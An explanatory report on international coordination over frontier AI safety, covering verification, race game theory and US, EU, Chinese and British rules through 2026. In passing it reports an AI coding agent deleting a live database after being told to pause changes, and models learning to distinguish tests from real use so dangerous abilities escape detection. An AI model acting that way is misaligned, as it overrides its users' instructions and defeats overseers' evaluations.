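# International coordination on AI safety: the United States, China, the European Union and Britain

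## What does coordination on AI safety mean, and why is it hard?

International coordination on AI safety means governments acting together, or at least in compatible ways, to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It ranges from statements that ministers sign at summits to proposals for treaties with inspectors. It became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2023, when the United States, China, the European Union and Britain each began to govern advanced AI in a different way, and Britain brought the other three to a summit at Bletchley Park.

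In this report, AI safety means preventing severe harm from misuse, accidents or loss of control. It does not include bias, privacy or copyright. The focus is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so any definition has to change as the technology advances. Some laws use a compute threshold, meaning that legal duties begin once a model's training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese and foreign experts wrote for a forum that China convenes, defines the frontier by capability, without a numerical threshold.

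### Severe risks and why they cross borders

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials. More severe misuse involves weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

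AI can cause harm by accident, without anyone misusing it. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes. A similar failure in a power grid would affect many more people. Loss of control is a more serious failure, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause this. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

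All of these risks cross borders. An attacker in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards. An uncontrolled system would threaten its developer's rivals as much as its developer.

Governments also have to act before they know how large the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be useless or harmful, while conclusive proof may come too late. A single government can decide for itself when to act, but coordination requires agreement among several governments that interpret the same limited evidence differently.

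### Forms of coordination, from declaration to treaty

| Form | What governments do | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Sign a joint political statement that creates no legal duty | A signature, and some embarrassment if it later acts otherwise |
| Voluntary code | Endorse practices that companies or states promise to follow | Public promises that outsiders can hold against it |
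| Shared testing | Run evaluations of models together, or exchange methods and results | Skilled staff, access to models, and openness with a partner |
| Technical standard | Settle a common way to build, measure or report | Long committee work, and changes to its companies' products |
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI incidents through an agreed line | Quick admission of failures it would rather hide |
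| Binding treaty with verification | Accept legal limits and let others check compliance | Less freedom of action, and outsiders' eyes on its data centres |

The table's order is rough, since a telephone line between two capitals can cost less than a standard that forces companies to redesign products. Most existing coordination is near the top of the table. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the declarations of the AI summits as soft law, meaning that no court can enforce them.

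Shared testing is the first form of coordination that needs real capacity. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes to run such tests. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reported that in 2026 the two jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Anyone can test an open-weight model without Beijing's permission, but testers of a closed model depend on the company that holds it.

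Standards matter because the same model can look safe under one test and dangerous under another. Governments have little to share through incident channels if they don't hear of failures at home. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference team assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

A treaty depends on verification, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Arms control offers uneven precedents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as models, but only the chemical convention has an inspectorate to verify compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces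 Treaty, inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

What inspectors might check instead is the use of computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two: confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it says they are, and confirm that it has no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways to do so:

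- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The methods that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The hardware methods could offer more certainty, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research advances considerably. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical inspection can often replace missing technology. But inspection is politically difficult, since a state has to let the inspectors in.

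*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that signatories will probably prefer a treaty with a plausible exit, because a government's view of AI's risks and benefits can change faster than its views in most other fields. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts with limited declarations and voluntary disclosure and introduces verified limits only in later stages. Only the record can settle whether weaker measures lead to stronger ones.

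### Two powers and two games

An example from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows why states that fear the same outcome may still fail to prevent it. Two powers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
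| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A gets one more point by racing, whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B has the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Now suppose that racing endangers everyone, including the winner.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
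| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best by matching the other. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing; if B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 1 + *p* from racing, so being careful is better for A when *p* is greater than one half.

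Diplomatic tools have different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves little, since each side has reason to promise care and then race. Shared evidence helps only if it persuades both powers that their payoffs are really those of the second game. Verification helps if detected racing has consequences. A penalty of more than one point for racing makes care the better choice. Repetition can do the same if the powers face this choice every year and each can see what the other did. A side that races then gains one point that year but loses one point every year after, because the other side stops being careful.

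In the trust dilemma, a sincere promise is worth keeping, so communication can be enough to move both sides to the better outcome. With shared evidence, each power can see that the other recognizes the same danger. Imperfect verification is enough if it raises each side's confidence that the other will cooperate past a threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that this threshold falls as mutual care becomes more valuable. If the payoff from mutual care rises from 3 to 9, a one-in-eight chance that the other side will cooperate is enough. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint works only if each country can still respond in time when the other secretly pulls ahead.

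*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals value being ahead more than being safe when defeat looks immediate and loss of control looks distant. *The Manhattan Trap* argues the opposite, because a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could end in war or loss of control, and no state that wants to survive should prefer such a race.

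Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that whether the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither depends on how much damage one project is expected to do and whether a second project adds to it. In the model, each side chooses whether to start a process in which AI designs ever better AI. Doing so brings that side a benefit of 1 and inflicts expected damage *r* on both sides. If the damage from two projects adds up, both sides are better off racing at *r* = 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4, and at *r* = 3/2 neither should race even if the other does. If a second project adds no danger to the first, *r* = 3/2 instead gives a stag hunt. "They will do it anyway" then becomes a reason to join in, because joining brings the benefit without increasing the damage. Conitzer thinks the truth lies between these two assumptions. Scientific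 panels usually ask how dangerous AI is, but whether a second project adds to the danger matters just as much for diplomacy.

Among other simplifications, the tables treat the powers as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one side to be ahead and finds that the incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. In some cases, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The paper justifies including only two players by pointing to the concentration of chips and talent, but a third country with a good enough AI model could still undermine an agreement between the first two.

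Companies make many of the choices that the tables assign to states, and they face competition more directly. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Two companies that always play safe in that game earn 59 each, while two that never do earn 68 each before accounting for the risk of ruin. The pair therefore does better by playing safe only if that risk exceeds about 13%. A company that puts the risk at 10% and one that puts it at 20% would disagree about whether they are both better off playing safe.

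The same goes for states, and disagreement among them does the most damage. If A believes in the first table, it will race. B can see what A will do, so even if B believes in the second table, its best reply is to race as well, and one sceptical state is enough to make both race.

### Who holds what in 2026

The United States is far ahead of China in hardware and money, but its lead in what its models can do is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That estimate relies partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, so outsiders can already verify a data centre's capacity to some extent.

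American export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, help maintain that gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total, narrow the gap a little.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. The Chinese figure was $12.4 billion, though that figure leaves out much state-directed funding, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an American president who promised restraint would be promising it largely on behalf of these companies.

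China's models are closer to America's than these sums suggest. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a more practical measure. It found that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the paper warns that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which came later, still trailed the best American models by a wide margin. Even so, a safeguard that binds only the leading laboratories may protect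 for months rather than years.

Everyone else has more limited leverage. The European Union's market is large enough that American technology companies have changed their behavior to keep access to it. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, memory chips and other equipment that the American industry cannot do without. Britain has expertise in its AI Security Institute, which employs over 100 technical staff and has priority access to top models, but it has far less money than the United States. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion in British public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, which is the most in Europe but well under 1% of what American investors spent in 2025 alone.

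Such countries are middle powers: states that have diplomatic, technical or market influence but cannot match the United States or China in AI resources. Their dependence can suddenly become obvious. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

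A middle power may still try to act as a convenor, a state that seeks influence by choosing the participants, setting the agenda and drafting the text. Its prospects depend on whether the great powers believe they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough for the convenor to provide evidence and a place to talk. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to make racing less attractive, and no middle power can do that alone.

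## How did the US, the EU, China and Britain govern AI in 2023, and what became of their rules?

A government can share with its partners only what it learns from its own companies, so it has little to pass on if none of them has to report a dangerous model. In 2023 the four governments gave themselves very different powers over AI companies. The United States relied first on promises from companies and then on a Korean War-era law. The EU agreed on a general AI law, China required public chatbots to pass a review before launch, and Britain left AI to its existing regulators.

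### United States

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have outside experts test new models before release, guard unreleased models against theft, publish what each model could and could not do, and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

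Biden added a legal duty on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. The duty was only to report, so a company with alarming test results could still release its model.

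Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk a year in prison. Republicans objected that Congress had never meant the Act for this purpose, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, which they said held back innovation. Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first public model above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which appeared a month after the repeal, so the reporting requirement had little effect while it was in force.

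The law firm Linklaters read the repeal as a sign that Trump wanted to regulate AI more lightly. That approach lasted until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals that the company at first refused to release it to the public. Trump was due to sign an order in response on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. According to PBS News, he told reporters that he would not risk America's lead over China. The draft he rejected gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

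On 2 June he signed a version with 30 days, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It works in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, measures the cyber skills of AI models with a classified benchmark and decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
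2. A developer can ask whether a model that it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

This only loosely resembles the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, though PPC Land (2026) describes the two as closely matched. Biden's order required information from any company above a compute threshold, whereas Trump asks for the model itself, depending on what it can do. Trump's order also covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)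 interprets this as part of a broader shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security against attack.

The review is formally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points to the substantial apparatus behind it, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls the review "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'". The directive that made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June helps explain why. It followed reports that users had got past safeguards, and it kept the models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Developers now know that if they decline the review, the government can hurt them in other ways.

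Outsiders have little means of judging the review. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The NSA both writes the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no independent expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests giving part of the job to federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI companies. The Congressional Research Service adds that a big developer could stay out, and that 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The civilian testing body, CAISI, is also less separate from politics than it was. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards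 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Trump has also returned to company promises. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee the whole process. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises about who inside a company must answer for failures, but like them it creates no legal duty.

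The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects whistleblowers but does not let California stop a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

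Trump wants one national policy instead, and called it a condition of American "dominance" in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so he needs the courts or Congress. The Justice Department has joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). In the House, a Republican and a Democrat drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators produced a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington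 block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft has become law. After the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks that a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will survive.

### European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

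| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet | Banned |
| High risk | Screening job applicants, scoring credit, medical devices | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, with a check before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

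A model like GPT-4 did not fit rules based on use, because the same model can filter spam in one product and screen job applicants in another. The European Parliament wanted duties for the developers of such general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest. The three governments argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that codes of conduct would be enough for the models. France and Germany also had national champions to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which hoped to catch up with American companies.

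The compromise of December 2023 has two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, have testers try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance because it has many business users.

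The EU set its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower than Biden's, so that its rules would reach the best models of 2023. Biden chose a level that no known model had reached, so that his government would hear about the next generation early.

The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the largest models should examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must send the Commission a report on each model before release and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days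 for some other harms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

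In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, which had been due to start on 2 August. An amendment that took effect six days before that date moved them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards were late and that companies could not comply with rules whose details did not exist. It was also worried about Europe's competitiveness. The delay matters less for AI safety in the sense used here than the headlines suggested, because the duties that address severe harm from frontier models stayed in place.

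Legal power over a model does not guarantee access to it. The European Commission announced an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land, two months after the model's launch.

### China

China had rules for chatbots in force before any of the other three. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that the public in mainland China can use. Research laboratories and companies that use AI only internally are exempt. The measures set no compute threshold, so a model's size does not affect whether they apply.

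A provider has three main duties. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which regulators take to include practically any public chatbot, it must carry out a security assessment. It must also file its algorithm with the regulator, describing what the system does and how the company has assessed it. Finally, it is responsible for the content its service generates, which must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm national unity. If illegal content appears, the provider has to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

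In practice the assessment works like a licence. Officials test a service before it opens to the public, and Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August 2023, only after it had passed. A technical document of February 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, so a model could pass and still be dangerous if used in a biology laboratory.

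Beijing regulated AI to maintain political control and promote industrial growth, and the revisions to its rules show the tension between these aims. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true, which no language model can guarantee. The final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it adds the exemption for research.

China's later rules have tightened control of content and begun, less strictly, to address severe risks. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. In the same month, a standards committee published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to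 the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks. China thus has the strictest review process of the four, but its reviewers mostly check for risks other than those that Western frontier rules address.

### Britain

Britain deliberately created no new powers. In a white paper of March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

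- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

In Britain, the medicines regulator would oversee AI in medicine and the financial regulator AI in banking, under principles that had no legal force. Ministers argued that a statute would soon be out of date and might drive away investment, and Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate". This arrangement suits AI that does one job but works badly for frontier models, because nobody regulates a model until someone uses it for a particular purpose. By February 2024 the government itself expected that the developers of the most capable systems would eventually need binding duties.

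Labour promised such duties in its 2024 manifesto, for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the intention, but no bill followed. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" but did not specify where legislation was necessary. His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), offers a better argument for delay than Sunak's. He said Parliament's early laws against child labour achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, so expertise matters as much as statute. The AI Security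 Institute has the expertise, but unlike the 1833 inspectors it has no statute to enforce and no legal right to inspect AI companies.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans, which include a cabinet committee on AI, £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence, and an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. He wants other countries to accept four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. In Britain, though, he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, sets duties for the potential victims of AI-enabled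 attacks but none for the companies that build the models. Hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and IT providers would have to meet tougher standards and report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Britain will seek an international agreement before it considers a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a British law could do little about frontier development because it takes place in America and China, and that companies might respond to one by withholding their newest models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) presents this as his answer to calls for compulsory independent testing. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)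 quotes him in its headline.

The fear that regulation would cost Britain access to AI products has some basis. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for months after their American launch in 2024, though it blamed competition law and not the AI Act. This risk is a good argument against a demanding test that only Britain requires. It is a much weaker argument against a law that copies what companies already do for the EU and California, since a developer could send Britain the safety framework it wrote for California. Britain's restraint also does not guarantee access, as British users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order.

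### One model, four sets of rules

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public in all four places, and its model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, which was released in 2024 and which anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model in the example took about 30% more.

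Under the American rules of 2023, the developer would not have had to report its model, which reaches only half of Biden's threshold. It probably would not have had to report its cluster either. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed, would finish the training in 72 days, and their combined peak is a fifth of the reporting threshold for clusters. In the EU, the same model is at five times the threshold and is subject to every duty for systemic risk, although these duties, agreed in December 2023, did not bind anyone until August 2025. China would have required an assessment and a filing even if the model had been a thousand times smaller. In Britain, the developer would have been subject to the same data protection, consumer and equality laws as any other business.

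The table compares those results with the duties on the same model if it came out in December 2026.

| Place | Rules in their 2023 form | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No duty to report; promises on testing and watermarks if the company had signed them | No duty; an invitation to the 30-day review if the NSA rates the model's cyber skills highly enough; the accord's controls if the company signed it |
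| United States, states | No frontier law | None in California, because the model is below 10^26; New York's law starts in January 2027 |
| European Union | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, plus documentation and copyright duties, all to apply later | The same duties, now binding and with fines |
| China | Security assessment, algorithm filing, control of content, labels | The same, with stricter labelling |
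| Britain | Existing law only | Existing law only, with an offer of evaluation by the AI Security Institute |

California counts the compute that a developer adds later through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the state's law would apply if this developer used a little more than another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve its model. Under the EU's guidelines, a different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version as a new developer if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

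The example also shows that compute is a crude measure of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, for a model that competed with the best American ones of its day. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. The NSA's benchmark avoids this problem by measuring skill directly, but a developer cannot work out from public information whether its model will qualify, whereas anyone who knows the size of a training run can compare it with 10^25.

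### Where the rules have converged

The EU's rules and California's are the most alike. Both require the largest developers to write down how they assess catastrophic risks, publish or submit something about each new model, and report serious incidents within days. The big American companies therefore work to a rough transatlantic standard, although the US government has not agreed to one. All four governments now accept that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. In 2023 only China had officials test a product before its launch. Now the NSA, the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute all expect to see something of the strongest models early. The AI Office does so by law, and the other two by arrangement with the companies.

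The four governments still differ in what they look for, and the same word can mean different things from one place to another. In California, an "incident" is an event such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, or the theft of its parameters that leads to injury. In Britain's cyber bill it is an attack on a hospital or a water company, and China's interim measures require a provider to report illegal content. If the four governments agreed to share incident reports now, they would be exchanging records of different things.

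Their reasons also differ, and will be harder to reconcile than their definitions. Trump opposes anything that might slow America down in its competition with China, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons. The EU wants one set of rules for its single market, and has enough customers to make companies follow them. China is mainly concerned with what its own citizens read, and its rules leave developers fairly free as long as the public cannot use the product. Britain wants investment and early access to models that it does not build. Only Britain is waiting for international agreement before it legislates, though it would need its own law to carry out any agreement that put binding duties on developers.

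The rules also differ in how long other governments can rely on them. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and the review that Trump created rests on the same kind of presidential order. The EU needed the consent of both its Parliament and its member states to postpone even part of its AI Act. In the US, only state rules do not depend on who is president, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

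## Which international initiatives competed in 2023, and what divided them?

In 2023 governments produced or promised several texts on AI that were not binding and so needed no parliament's approval. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, wrote a code of conduct for developers. The United States and the EU had promised a code of their own, and China proposed principles for the whole world.

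| Initiative | Sponsor and members | What it asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic code, promised on 31 May 2023 | The United States and the EU, with other "like-minded" countries free to join | Risk audits and transparency from AI companies | None; the sponsors endorsed the G7's code instead of issuing their own |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | China, addressing all countries | Equal rights to develop AI, testing by level of risk, human control, a UN institution | None; a statement by one government |
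| Hiroshima code of conduct, 30 October 2023 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the EU | Eleven actions by developers, including outside testing, security and public reports | None; companies choose whether to follow it |

### From a transatlantic code to the Hiroshima code

The Trade and Technology Council was a forum where American cabinet members met European commissioners. At its meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, the commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said they expected to draft a voluntary AI code "within weeks". They planned to present it to the G7 as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*. IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says* reported that Vestager also hoped to bring in Canada, Britain, Japan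 and India.

The meeting's formal record, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), does not mention a code in its AI section. It describes three expert groups, on terminology, standards and the measurement of risks, and a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions. That list may have been the more useful product, because "incident" still means different things in California, Britain and China.

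No separate transatlantic code followed. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council endorsed the G7's code in January 2024 (European Commission factsheet, 2024). At the next meeting, in April, the two sides set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI safety institute, and encouraged developers to apply the G7's code (White House, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2024).

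The council has not met since. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* predicted that the new administration would ignore the council rather than abolish it, and Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* later called it "now-dormant". Congress never had a formal role in approving the council's results, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* points out, so a new president could stop attending.

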